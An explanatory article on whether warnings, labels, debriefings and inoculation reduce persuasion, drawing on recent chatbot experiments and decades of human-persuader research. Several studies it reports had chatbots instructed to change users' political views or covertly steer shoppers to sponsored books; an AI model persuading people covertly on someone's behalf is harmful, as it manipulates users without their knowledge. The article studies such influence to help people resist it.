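# When warnings protect people from AI persuasion, and why they often fail

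## What is a forewarning, and how is its effect measured?

A forewarning is advance notice to people of an attempt to influence them. Psychologists have run experiments on forewarnings since the early 1960s, at first with speeches and written appeals from human persuaders. Interest has revived with chatbots and writing assistants, because a company or campaign can instruct such a system to favour one side of a question when it interacts with very large numbers of people.

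Recent results look contradictory. In an experiment led by Cornell University researchers, people answered survey questions on divisive political issues while an autocomplete tool suggested text that favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards that side, and warnings before or after the task did not help, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, reported that a short warning before a conversation with a chatbot instructed to change people's views reduced the change by 48 per cent. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that disclosing a chatbot's instructions roughly halved its effect, but a notice that it was an AI made no measurable difference.

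These warnings differed in content, and people were influenced to different degrees after receiving them. To compare the results, we need terms for describing both the warnings and the influence, and we need to know what a figure like 48 per cent is a percentage of.

### What a warning can contain

*Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003), a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of more than forty earlier experiments, recorded what people learned from each warning: the topic of the coming appeal, the position it would take, or the speaker's intent to persuade. Warnings often combined these. Here, an "intent warning" is any forewarning that the source means to persuade, whether or not it also gives the position the source will argue.

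The content of a warning limits how people can respond to it. If they know what position the message will take, they can start counterarguing (producing objections) before they read it. People who know only that someone will try to persuade them have nothing specific to object to yet, but they can still read the message more critically when it comes. They may also resist simply because they feel that someone is threatening their freedom to hold their own view. Psychologists call this reaction reactance, and it doesn't require knowing the topic.

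AI systems can also carry an identity label, which says only that the source or author is an AI. It doesn't tell people the AI's purpose, which may be to teach, to sell or to book a table. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared a label with an intent warning. One group saw a card explaining that their conversation partner was an AI chatbot and not a person. Another group saw the same card with an added box that began "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and went on to give the position it would defend and the text of its instructions.

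The table sets these notices beside two treatments that people easily confuse with them, using an invented chatbot that argues for rent control.

| Treatment | Timing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of topic and position | Before | "You will now hear a case for rent control." |
| Intent warning | Before | "This chatbot will try to change your mind." |
| Identity label | Before or during | "You are talking with an AI." |
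| Inoculation | Before | "Someone will try to win you over by saying that rent control keeps homes cheap, but that argument overlooks people who are still looking for a home." |
| Debriefing | After | "The chatbot you just used had instructions to argue for rent control." |

Inoculation warns of an attack on a belief and supplies a weakened version of the attack with a rebuttal. Wood and Quinn left inoculation experiments out of their synthesis because the preliminary message already contains material on the issue. If people then resist, either the warning or the arguments may be responsible. Debriefing comes after the message, so it can't change how people read or listen to it and can only prompt them to revise a view they have already formed. Wood and Quinn excluded such warnings too. By the same definition, the notice the Cornell team gave after the writing task was a debriefing.

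### Open argument and covert influence

Influence is most open when a chatbot argues for a position. For example, a user says they oppose a policy, and the chatbot responds with studies and statistics that support the policy. Even if the chatbot doesn't disclose its instructions, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, every reply shows which side it is arguing for, so a user who has been warned knows which sentences to doubt.

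Influence is covert when the person does not notice its presence, direction or purpose. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) created such a case in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Participants chose an e-book with a chatbot's help, unaware that the researchers had marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored and told the chatbot to steer people towards those titles. Each suggestion looked like an answer to the user's own request. Fewer than one in four participants reported noticing any bias.

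Autocomplete is even less like an argument. When a person starts typing their view on whether the death penalty should be legal, the tool suggests an ending to the sentence that disagrees with them. The suggestion appears as a draft of the writer's own opinion, not as a case addressed to them. Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among participants who used none of the suggested text.

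Covert persuasion can have less effect than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), some participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Over eight weeks, this changed attitudes about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation did. Much of that gap probably reflects lower exposure, since 40 per cent of the people with the covert chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. To measure the effect of a warning, a study must therefore compare people who received the same persuasion in the same amount.

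### The standard experiment

Most of the chatbot experiments follow one plan. Participants first rate their agreement with a policy, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign them to see a warning or not. Everyone talks with the same persuasive chatbot, then answers the same questions again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes this before-and-after measurement with a three-item scale, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr adopted the procedure. They also withheld participants' group assignments from the server running the chatbot, so the chatbot could not argue differently with people who had seen a warning.

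Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so the warning explains any difference beyond chance. Comparing warned and unwarned people who all received the message isolates the warning's effect. Wood and Quinn also made this their main comparison. Comparing warned people with people who received neither the warning nor the message would measure the combined effect of the warning and the message.

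Although the groups are alike to begin with, asking for people's attitudes beforehand makes the results more precise. People start out far apart on most political questions, which makes small effects hard to detect unless the analysis accounts for each person's starting point. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, cite an estimate that detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations takes about 1,000 respondents with a single measurement and between 200 and 600 with two. In their own experiments, with 13,163 American adults, asking twice slightly reduced the measured effects. One long-standing worry is that people like to appear consistent with their first answer.

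The change within a single group is a less reliable measure. Orchinik and Rand had their chatbot argue for higher answers with participants who started below 40 and for lower answers with those who started above 60. Some people's first answers are extreme partly by chance, so their second answers tend to be closer to the middle even if nothing has persuaded them. In this design, that shift counts as movement towards the chatbot's position. Orchinik and Rand therefore treat the difference between warned and unwarned participants as a clean causal estimate, but not the raw change in either group.

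### Points, per cent and standard deviations

Suppose that unwarned participants move 10 points towards the chatbot's position and warned participants move 6. These movements are the attitude shifts, and suppose also that attitudes in the sample have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) of 25 points. The effect of the warning can then take three forms:

- in points: 10 − 6 = 4
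- in per cent: (10 − 6) ÷ 10 = 40 per cent
- in standard deviations: (10 − 6) ÷ 25 = 0.16

The percentage gives the share of the persuasion that the warning removed, which is what most readers want to know, but it depends heavily on how far people moved without the warning. A fall from 1 point to 0.6 is also a 40 per cent reduction, but it is too small to matter much. The percentage also depends on drift, the movement that would have happened without the chatbot. If drift accounts for 2 points in each group, the chatbot moved people by 8 points without the warning and 4 with it, so the warning removed half of its effect. The difference between the groups is still 4 points.

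The size of the reduction also depends on how results are averaged across topics. Orchinik and Rand's 48 per cent is an average of percentage reductions across topics and types of warning. They also report an average reduction of 2.06 points, and an average shift of 8.42 points among people who weren't warned. Dividing the first by the second gives about 24 per cent, so "roughly half" is less firm than it sounds. Both figures are correct. They can differ because the unwarned shift varied a great deal between topics, and a meta-analysis gives more weight to its more precise estimates, which may not be the same ones for points as for percentages.

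Standard deviations let researchers compare studies that use different scales. In the basic-income experiment, the single open conversation moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or 0.36 standard deviations. But effects in standard deviations are harder to interpret intuitively. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent warning reduced persuasion by 6.77 points compared with no disclosure. That is about half the chatbot's effect, but it is also 0.25 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider small.

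### What a failed warning can show

If the invented experiment had 100 people per group and the researchers compared only final attitudes, the 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data) around the 4-point difference would run from about −3 to 11. This interval includes zero, so the difference would not be statistically significant. It also includes 10, so the same data would be compatible with a warning that removes the chatbot's influence completely. With 1,000 people per group, the interval would shrink to about 2 to 6, and the same 4-point difference would be significant.

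Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, give a medical example of mistaking a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack showed a significant benefit, so doctors were slow to appreciate the treatment. The pooled trials showed a 22 per cent reduction in deaths.

The same caution applies to the book-shopping experiment. With an unlabelled persuasive chatbot, 61.2 per cent of participants chose a sponsored title; with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, 55.5 per cent did. Salvi and colleagues found no significant difference, but their standard errors imply a 95 per cent interval from roughly 12 percentage points fewer sponsored choices to 1 point more. The warning and labels may have helped somewhat, though most participants who saw them still chose a sponsored title.

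To argue that a warning has no effect worth caring about, researchers need an equivalence test. They first set lower and upper bounds at the smallest effects that would matter, ideally before collecting data. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain, where patients start to feel "slightly better" at a change of about 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual procedure of two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out effects at or below the lower bound, and the other does the same for effects at or above the upper bound. If both succeed, meaning that the 90 per cent confidence interval falls entirely between the bounds, researchers can conclude that the effect is close enough to zero to ignore.

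Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this for their identity label, setting the bounds at 3.7 points in either direction, or 0.15 standard deviations. The label group differed from the group with no label by 0.06 points, and the 90 per cent interval, from −1.97 to 2.08, was well within the bounds. This is evidence that the label had almost no effect, which a non-significant result alone would not have shown. However, the bounds were fairly generous. The chatbot moved unlabelled participants by 12.6 points, so a label that removed a quarter of its influence would have fallen within them. The interval itself makes so large an effect unlikely, because its lower end corresponds to a reduction of about 16 per cent.

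Many experiments are too small to rule out either a zero effect or one large enough to matter. Lakens calls such results undetermined. If the true effect is zero, an experiment needs 1,713 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out effects beyond 0.1 standard deviations, which would be 2.5 points in the invented experiment.

### Trust is a separate outcome

Researchers often ask participants how much they trust the chatbot, or AI in general. A fall in trust does not by itself show that a warning has worked, because a person can think less of a chatbot and still accept its argument about a policy. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites several studies in which disclosure changed people's evaluations of AI-generated content more readily than it changed what they selected or shared.

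Warnings can also reduce persuasion without much loss of trust in AI. Orchinik and Rand's warnings reduced the attitude shift, while trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100, with an interval from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69. That is welcome if it holds up, because people also use chatbots to get accurate information. A warning that protected people by making them distrust everything a chatbot says would make them doubt that information too, and researchers who measured only attitudes would miss this harm.

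## When did forewarning work against human persuaders?

In experiments with human persuaders, warnings usually made a message less persuasive. Wood and Quinn combined 17 comparisons between warned and unwarned people who had received the same message. On average, the warned people ended up 0.38 standard deviations further from the speaker's position, or nearly 10 points on the invented scale used earlier, where a standard deviation was 25 points. An earlier meta-analysis of 12 studies (Benoit, 1998) found almost the same average effect, about 0.37 standard deviations, converted from the correlation of 0.18 that Wood and Quinn report for it.

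However, across 20 studies that measured attitudes after the warning but before the message, people had moved towards the speaker's position by an average of 0.37 standard deviations.

### Agreement before the message, resistance after it

In several of these experiments, researchers told university students that they would soon hear a case for something they opposed, such as a compulsory comprehensive exam in the final year. Some students gave their opinion straight away, while others heard or read the case first.

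The two results differ partly because the comparison group changed. Before the message, researchers compared warned people with people who had received nothing. After it, they compared them with people who had received the message without a warning and had usually been persuaded by it. Seven experiments also allowed a comparison, after the message, with people who had received neither. Warned people were still 0.21 standard deviations closer to the speaker's position on average, although the results varied so widely that this average is uncertain. The averages therefore put warned people on the speaker's side of the baseline both before and after the message, and don't show them swinging from agreement to opposition. The message moved them less than it moved people who hadn't been warned.

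The early agreement seems to have been shallow, which may explain why it did not add to the message's effect. In seven experiments, researchers warned participants and then told some of them that the message would not come after all. Their attitudes were then about the same as those of people who had received no warning (a difference of 0.08 standard deviations).

Only two studies measured attitudes both between the warning and the message and again after the message, and in neither did early agreement turn into resistance. McGuire, who also developed inoculation, and Millman (1965) warned people of highly persuasive messages on general topics such as the difficulty of finding a cure for cancer. Before the message, warned people moved 0.24 standard deviations towards its position, which could have been chance. Afterwards, they did not differ from unwarned people. Hollander (1974) warned first-year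 students of an appeal to join the Peace Corps, an American overseas volunteer programme. Their views hardly changed before the appeal. After it, they had moved further towards it than unwarned students had, though the difference was significant only among women. Wood and Quinn point out that neither study used topics that mattered much to the participants, so there was little reason to expect strong resistance. But this leaves Wood and Quinn's account of what happens over time resting mainly on comparisons between different experiments.

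### Why people resist, and why they agree early

The most familiar explanation of resistance is counterarguing, in which a warning leads people to prepare objections and reasons for their own view. If this is how warnings work, they should work best when people care about the topic and have a chance to think about it, and fail when people are distracted. A warning that mentions only the speaker's intent should have little effect until the message begins.

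*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) fits this into a broader theory, in which how closely people examine an argument depends on their motivation and ability. Distraction and lack of knowledge reduce ability. An intent warning affects motivation, and it can change the direction of people's thinking as well as the amount. Because even careful thought can be one-sided, a warned person may look as hard for faults in a good argument as in a bad one.

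Reactance, by contrast, should not depend on people having time to prepare. It should produce the most resistance when a warning states the intent to persuade, because that most clearly threatens people's freedom to hold their own view.

The early agreement needs another explanation. McGuire and Millman proposed that people who expect to lose an argument protect their self-esteem by shifting toward the speaker's position before the message begins, so that they need not think of themselves as gullible. If so, they should shift most when the speaker is an expert or the message has a reputation for being convincing, and they should shift back if the message is cancelled. Cialdini and colleagues (1973) suggested instead that people move to the middle of the scale to look reasonable in front of others. In that case, they should move even if they know only the topic, and move more when they expect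 to state their views in public.

### Which predictions held

The table gives Wood and Quinn's averages in standard deviations, with the number of experiments in brackets. A plus sign means warned people were closer to the speaker's position than the comparison group was, and a minus sign means they were further away.

| Condition | Before the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|
| Main set of experiments | +0.37 (20) | −0.38 (17) |
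| Warning of intent only | no average given | −0.45 (5) |
| Warning of topic and position | +0.22 (8) | −0.42 (7) |
| Warning of intent, topic and position | +0.42 (8) | −0.39 (3) |
| Topic made more involving | −0.31 (3) | −0.92 (6) |
| Topic made less involving | +0.07 (3) | −0.01 (6) |
| Participants listed their thoughts after the warning | −0.02 (4) | −0.64 (3) |
| A task distracted participants after the warning | +0.60 (2) | +0.20 (3) |

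Many of these averages rest on a few small experiments. The experiments in the main set after the message averaged 95 participants. With two equal groups, an experiment of that size has slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.38 standard deviations.

Counterarguing has the best support. The clearest evidence comes from six experiments that compared topics that mattered more or less to participants' own lives. In four of them, researchers told some students that a new university policy would start soon and others that it was years away. Across the six experiments, warnings produced strong resistance on the more involving topics, with an average effect of 0.92 standard deviations, and almost none on the others. Two experiments by Chen and colleagues (1992) raised that average considerably, with effects of more than two standard deviations from only 10 and 20 people per group.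 Without them, the same calculation still gives about 0.6 for the more involving topics and less than 0.1 for the rest. One of the remaining experiments, by Dean and colleagues (1971), went against the pattern. It compared the election of a disliked politician with annual X-rays for tuberculosis, topics that differed in more than involvement.

The results for distraction also fit, since the warning made no detectable difference when participants had to do an unrelated task between the warning and the message. But early agreement still occurred when participants were distracted, which suggests that it takes little thought. The figure for thought-listing is larger than the average for the main set, but the difference could be due to chance.

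The evidence fits reactance less well. When attitudes were measured after the message, warnings that mentioned persuasive intent worked about as well as those that didn't. When attitudes were measured before the message, intent warnings were associated with more agreement, but reactance predicts less. Wood and Quinn do not treat this as a refutation, because it is unclear whether the experiments made people feel that their freedom was threatened. Fukada (1986) did find that people who had received an intent warning worried more about manipulation than other participants, at least before the message arrived. A warning of topic and position may also feel like pressure, even if it never mentions persuasion. If so, comparing the types of warning is a weak test of reactance.

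Most of the evidence on how opinions shifted before the message supports the gullibility explanation. People moved 0.71 standard deviations towards an expert's position in advance, but they did not move towards a peer's. They also moved further when researchers said that earlier audiences had found the message convincing (0.88) than when the researchers vouched for it themselves (0.34). McGuire had predicted little early agreement on factual questions, where changing one's mind can pass for open-mindedness, but people moved more on these than on matters of opinion. This may be because experiments on factual questions also tended to use expert speakers.

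Cialdini's explanation fits the evidence less well as a general account. Warnings that gave only the topic had no clear effect, and people generally moved less when they expected to defend their views in public. The explanation may still hold when people expect to discuss a topic they care little about with someone who disagrees. In two experiments, participants in this situation moved 0.87 standard deviations towards the other person's view, compared with 0.29 when participants expected to give their opinions privately.

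Few of the original researchers asked participants how the warning made them feel, so Wood and Quinn had to infer people's motives from their final attitudes. The evidence that thinking matters is therefore stronger than the evidence about why people think or agree as they do.

### Does time to prepare help?

If people use a warning to prepare objections, an earlier warning should work better. Freedman and Sears (1965) tested this with high-school students and an appeal to limit teenage driving. Some students were warned just before the appeal, while others were warned, filled in a short questionnaire and waited several minutes before the appeal. Wood and Quinn calculated that students with no delay ended up 0.16 standard deviations closer to the appeal's position than people who had received neither warning nor appeal, compared with 0.09 for students who had waited. The difference is in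 the expected direction but small, and neither figure is clearly different from zero.

Hass and Grady (1975), in *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, varied both the content and the timing of the warning. Participants learned the speaker's topic and position, the speaker's intent to persuade, or the topic alone, either ten minutes before the message or immediately before it. The intent warning reduced persuasion with or without the delay, but the warning of topic and position worked only with the delay. This fits the idea that people need time to prepare counterarguments but not to feel reactance. However, Allyn and Festinger (1961) told people the topic and position with no delay and still found resistance of 0.51 standard deviations.

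In two experiments, Petty and Cacioppo (1977) had participants write down their thoughts between the warning and the message. Warned participants wrote objections to the coming position and arguments for their own. After the message, they were about 0.75 standard deviations further from the speaker's position than people who had received neither the warning nor the message, so the appeal had in effect backfired. This protection was much stronger than the average warning gave, but the writing exercise may have contributed as much as the warning. Outside an experiment, people can ignore a warning, and no one asks them to write down their objections.

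Across the wider literature, delay makes no consistent difference. Benoit found no effect of the time between warning and message. In Wood and Quinn's studies of attitudes before the message, people already agreed with it to a similar extent whether researchers asked for their views immediately or after two to ten minutes. Three experiments that combined a delay with a short questionnaire showed no average effect of warnings on attitudes after the message.

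Wood and Quinn then examined the three experiments that had varied the delay, by Freedman and Sears, Hass and Grady, and Petty and Cacioppo. In these, people with time to prepare did resist more, by 0.34 standard deviations. All three had used topics that mattered to the participants, such as driving restrictions, bus fares and exams. Wood and Quinn concluded that a delay gives people time to think but no reason to, and that it helps mainly those who are already motivated.

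Jacks and Devine (2000) reported results that are hard to reconcile with this. They varied whether people received a warning and whether they had a two-minute delay. People who considered the issue important resisted strongly in every condition. Among the others, those who had both the warning and the delay resisted most. Their resistance seemed to come mainly from irritation and less from negative thoughts, which sounds closer to reactance than to carefully preparing objections. But the researchers measured irritation without controlling it, so they could not be sure that it caused the resistance.

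The two results may be compatible, because an issue can affect someone soon without being important to them. Students who would have to sit an exam in spring have a good reason to think about exam policy, even if they have no strong feelings about it. People with strong feelings may already resist so much that a warning adds little. If that is right, warnings help most when people have a reason to think about an issue but would not otherwise be on their guard. No single experiment described here tests this directly.

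### The conditions for a useful warning

Quinn and Wood (2004), in *Forewarnings of Influence Appeals*, drew on the findings to recommend that a warning point out the threat to the person's view, encourage them to think about specific aspects of the issue, and reach them when nothing is distracting them. It should not threaten their self-image, because people who fear looking gullible may agree in advance so that they have to change their view less later.

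This last danger is probably smaller than it sounds. An expert speaker or a reputedly powerful message increased agreement before people received the message, but neither made a detectable difference afterward. Stressing how easily people are fooled could do more harm if they have to decide something before the message comes, such as whether to sign up for a sales meeting.

The experiments also provide little evidence about people with no prior opinion, because nearly all the messages opposed what participants already thought. Wood and Quinn checked whether warnings worked better when participants were likely to have had an opinion beforehand. They found no significant difference, but there were too few studies to rule one out. Counterarguing would still be harder for someone who has never thought about the issue and has no arguments to draw on.

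A warning seems to work even if people don't know in advance which view the speaker will attack. Warnings that a speaker intended to persuade reduced persuasion about as much as warnings that gave the speaker's position. This is probably because the speaker then stated the position openly, so people could be suspicious of it as they listened.

Even successful warnings removed only part of the persuasion. In Fukada's experiment, warned people were 0.85 standard deviations closer to the speaker's position than people who received neither message nor warning, and 0.54 further from it than unwarned people who received the same message. The message therefore moved unwarned people about 1.39 standard deviations, and the warning reduced that shift by roughly 39 per cent. A similar calculation gives a reduction of about 34 per cent for people in Hass and Grady's experiment who received the message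 without delay. It gives about 70 per cent for an experiment by Romero and colleagues (1996), although the warned groups in its two comparisons were not quite the same. The 39 and 34 per cent reductions are close to those researchers have since reported for openly persuasive chatbots.

Warnings can also reduce persuasion without improving judgement. If warned people rejected only bad arguments, warnings should protect them more against weak messages than against strong ones, but Wood and Quinn found no significant difference. The evidence is too thin to show that warned people reject good and bad arguments equally, but it gives no sign that they became better at telling them apart.

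Little is known about how long the protection lasts. Wood and Quinn found usable delayed measurements in only one report, by Dean (1974), who asked again after two weeks. They left these measurements out of their averages because they had no others to combine them with. Their literature search ended in 1999, and most of the experiments date from the 1960s and 1970s. The more recent experiments in the set tended to find stronger resistance after the message, but the analysis could not establish why.

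Participants in these experiments also had to be on guard only once, for a few minutes, against one message on one topic. Wood and Quinn included only warnings of a specific message that would follow within 15 minutes, and they excluded studies in which a different message arrived or the message argued both sides. Petty and Cacioppo point out that people have too little time and attention to examine every message they receive, so they must choose which ones deserve the effort. Someone who reads a single warning and then uses the same source every day for weeks would have to make that choice repeatedly.

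## What does inoculation add to a warning?

In the forewarning experiments, people resisted best when they could think of their own objections. A warning only gives them a reason to look for objections, while inoculation supplies some by rebutting a weakened version of the attack in advance.

The name comes from an analogy with vaccination. McGuire thought that people avoid arguments against their beliefs. When nobody around them questions a belief, they hold it confidently but have no practice defending it, much as a body raised without germs has little immunity to them. They may then give the belief up at the first serious challenge. A weakened attack should prompt them to build defences without changing their minds.

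### From threat to practice

*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) divides a typical inoculation into two steps. The first is threat, the realisation that one's belief is open to attack. An explicit forewarning can create it, or just seeing an unexpected counterargument. The second is refutational preemption, which states some opposing arguments in advance and rebuts them. People should then have the motivation and some material to think of further reasons for their view and practise defending it on their own.

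McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, gave students texts of this kind. One defended the belief that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. It began by calling the belief obviously true, but added that people occasionally hear misguided attacks on it and would be wise to know the fallacies. It then named two objections, for instance that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities and would interfere with specialisation among doctors, and rebutted each in a paragraph. The text was about 600 words long.

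Other students read a supportive text of the same length, which gave two reasons for annual check-ups and mentioned no objections. An inoculation also contains information that favours the belief, so if it protects people better than a supportive text does, the favourable information alone cannot be the reason.

### The first experiments

McGuire and his colleague Papageorgis published their first experiment in 1961. They needed beliefs that people held strongly but had never heard anyone attack, and found them in health advice, such as brushing one's teeth after every meal. More than three-quarters of the students marked complete agreement on a scale up to 15. The students read or wrote defences of some of these beliefs, and two days later they read strong attacks on the same beliefs.

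Vinson (1978) gives the average scores in *Resistance to Persuasion*. Belief stood at 12.62 without an attack and fell to 6.64 when an undefended belief was attacked. After an attack, it stood at 7.39 with supportive arguments and just above 10 among students who had seen the objections rebutted. The rebuttals prevented about 60 per cent of the drop, and the supportive arguments about 13 per cent.

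Before the attack, the supportive arguments had looked like the better defence because they raised belief the most. McGuire called this the "paper tiger" effect. Testing a protective message by asking people how sure they feel after reading it can therefore be misleading.

In 1962 McGuire and Papageorgis added an explicit warning of the attack to supportive arguments and to rebuttals. The warning made both more effective, but it helped the supportive arguments more, as the theory predicts. Students who read only that annual check-ups are a good thing have no reason to pay attention until someone mentions an attack, but rebuttals already show them that the belief has critics. Since a rebuttal partly serves as a warning, the effects of the two do not simply add up.

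### Arguments that nobody rebutted

An inoculation would be of limited use if it protected people only against the arguments it rebuts, because its writer has to guess what the persuader will say, and a persuader who knows about the inoculation can say something else. The breadth of protection also matters for the theory. If people resist only the arguments they have seen rebutted, we can explain their resistance by what they learned about those arguments, without supposing that they developed anything like immunity.

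McGuire's 1961 study of 168 students tested this by attacking some beliefs with the arguments the defence had rebutted and others with new ones. The attack came immediately after the defence. Belief averaged 12.44 with neither attack nor defence, and an attack without a defence reduced it to 9.94. The table gives the scores of students who read a defence first.

| Defence read before the attack | Attack used the rebutted arguments | Attack used new arguments |
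|---|---|---|
| Supportive arguments only | does not apply | 10.54 |
| Rebuttals only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Supportive arguments and rebuttals | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Rebuttals alone prevented nearly 90 per cent of the damage from the arguments they addressed, but none of the damage from new arguments. Giving students supportive arguments as well prevented about half of the damage from new arguments, although supportive arguments alone did not protect students reliably.

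An earlier experiment by Papageorgis and McGuire, which left a week between defence and attack, had given a much more encouraging result. By Vinson's account, the attack lowered undefended beliefs from 13.23 to 5.73, but students who had read rebuttals of different arguments fell only to 8.70. The rebuttals thus prevented about 40 per cent of the damage, and rebutting the arguments used in the attack did not work significantly better. The inoculated students also found the attack less credible, rating its arguments at roughly 45 out of 70, compared with about 54 among students who had read no defence. It hardly mattered whether the rebuttals had dealt with those particular arguments. Seeing a few objections fail may have made the students suspicious of the rest.

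McGuire attributed the discrepancy to the delay. Rebuttals shake people's confidence and make them want better reasons for their belief, but people who have never defended a belief need time to find such reasons. Supportive arguments supply them at once, which would explain why the combination worked without a delay. He predicted that protection against new arguments would grow with time and then fade as the motivation to find reasons wore off.

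Later evidence supports the broad protection better than the predicted timing. Banas and Rains's 2010 meta-analysis of 54 tests of inoculation found that, on average, people resisted new arguments about as well as those the inoculation had rebutted. The predicted early growth in resistance did not appear. Resistance was just as strong immediately after the inoculation as after a moderate delay, and it declined after about two weeks. The analysis included none of McGuire's own experiments because his reports lacked the necessary statistics.

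McGuire's 1961 study also bears on debriefing. For half of the defended beliefs, the defence came after the attack instead of before it, and it worked equally well. When the defence rebutted the arguments used in the attack, belief stood at 12.31 if the rebuttals came after the attack and 12.16 if they came before it. So a belief can be repaired after an attack, at least within minutes and with a text that answers the specific arguments. A notice that only reveals the persuasion attempt gives people much less help in answering those arguments.

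### Is it stronger than a warning?

Banas and Rains found that inoculation worked better than no treatment by about 0.42 standard deviations (converted from the effect sizes that Fransen and colleagues quote) and better than supportive arguments by about 0.22. The smaller figure is less certain because only about half of the studies compared inoculation with supportive arguments.

The first figure is surprisingly close to the 0.38 that Wood and Quinn found for warnings without rebuttals. But the two averages come from different experiments, with different topics and messages, so they don't establish that rebuttals add almost nothing. The warnings in Wood and Quinn's analysis also came no more than 15 minutes before the message, while in many inoculation experiments the message came days later. Rebuttals may mainly make the protection last, and add less to its initial strength. To test this,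 researchers would have to give some people a warning and others a warning with rebuttals, then attack both groups' beliefs at several intervals.

Banas and Rains also found no sign that inoculations which aroused more threat produced more resistance. This is a problem for the theory, which holds that threat sets off the process that builds resistance. But studies usually measure threat by asking people how threatened they feel, and a person may become motivated to defend a belief without feeling anything they would call a threat.

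The most careful recent test is by Fransen and colleagues, who repeated the first experiment with 679 students from three Dutch universities. They used the beliefs that antibiotics have been very beneficial and that investing in education is important. The attack came two to seven days after the defence. Belief fell by 2.22 points among untreated students, by 2.40 among those who had read supportive arguments and by 1.40 among those who had read rebuttals. On this measure, inoculation prevented 37 per cent of the loss.

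The real benefit was probably somewhat smaller. Students gave their first rating after reading the defence, and the inoculated group started slightly lower than the untreated group, at 12.91 against 13.13, so they had a little less to lose. After the attack, they averaged 11.51, against 10.91 for untreated students. That advantage of 0.60 points is 27 per cent of the untreated group's loss. The researchers had also excluded 188 students whose first rating was below 10. Because they did this after the treatment, the exclusion may have removed different kinds of people from each group.

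Inoculation clearly protected the belief about education, but for the belief about antibiotics, its advantage over no treatment was small enough to be due to chance. The antibiotics texts were the originals, more than 60 years old, and Fransen and colleagues suspect that students no longer found them convincing.

They also had trouble finding beliefs that still went unquestioned. When they tested McGuire's original health beliefs on 56 students, average agreement ranged from 6.25 to 11.73 out of 15, below the 13 they required. McGuire had doubted that his results would carry over to controversial issues. People who know that others disagree with them don't need a rebuttal to alert them that their belief can be challenged, so he expected supportive arguments to do better on such issues. Such people might even avoid a text that reminds them of strong objections.

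### Teaching the method instead of the arguments

Each topic needs its own rebuttal. Technique-based inoculation tries to avoid this by teaching people to recognise a manipulative method, such as frightening language or a false choice between two options, on any topic. Here the weakened attack is a harmless example of the method, and the rebuttal explains how the method works. Researchers who use technique-based inoculation against misinformation often call it prebunking, though people also use that word for simple warnings and labels.

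In the best-known early field test, in 2022, Roozenbeek and colleagues bought advertising slots on YouTube and showed short videos about manipulation techniques to American viewers of political news. Within 24 hours, some viewers answered a quiz question asking them to identify the technique. Those who had seen the videos answered correctly about 5 to 10 per cent more often than a control group, according to *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026). Google later showed these and similar videos to hundreds of millions of people.

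Van der Linden and colleagues tested the idea on Instagram, where people scroll quickly and rarely stop for an advertisement. They made a 19-second video that warned of emotional manipulation and illustrated it with an invented headline linking yoga to "terrifying full body cancer". In February 2025 the video reached 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. Between one and ten days later, users who had watched at least half of it could receive a poll with a made-up headline and two answers to choose from, "fearmongering" or "false dilemma".

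Of the 403 users who replied after seeing the video, 59.6 per cent chose the correct answer, fearmongering, compared with 38.2 per cent of an equally large control group that had not seen it. Five months later the figures were 66.4 and 44.0 per cent, so the gap of about 21 percentage points had not narrowed. Users who had seen the video were also about three times as likely to click on a link for more information, though only 0.31 per cent of the poll's appearances led to a click.

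A gap that large from a 19-second video is impressive, but the study's design favoured the video. Instagram does not let researchers assign users at random, so they chose the control group by birth month, which is a reasonable substitute. A larger problem is that the treated group included only people who had watched half of an advertisement about manipulation, about 12 per cent of those it reached, while the control group was not selected for interest in this way. Fewer than 1 per cent of eligible users answered the poll, and at five months the two groups again responded at different rates.

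The question was also limited. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the control group scored below chance and the treated group only about 10 points above it. The correct answer always appeared on the left. A single question about one technique cannot show whether users had learned something general about manipulation or had only learned to connect scary headlines with the word "fearmongering".

The campaign was cheap, at $8.25 per thousand appearances of the video. But users scrolled on after most of those appearances, so the campaign cost about 16 cents for each user who watched at least half the video.

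### Recognising a technique and resisting it

Neither field study measured whether anyone became harder to persuade. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge this and call identifying a technique only a first step towards resistance. They point out that in laboratory studies, people who identify a technique also tend to rate misleading posts as less reliable. That is closer to resistance, but people who rate a post as unreliable may still change their opinion after reading it.

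Fransen and colleagues argue that McGuire's treatment works by getting people to think about a particular belief and find reasons for it. Someone who learns to spot fearmongering doesn't find new reasons for a belief, and may still be influenced by a message they know is misleading. They therefore see technique training as a different process from classical inoculation, although both are called inoculation.

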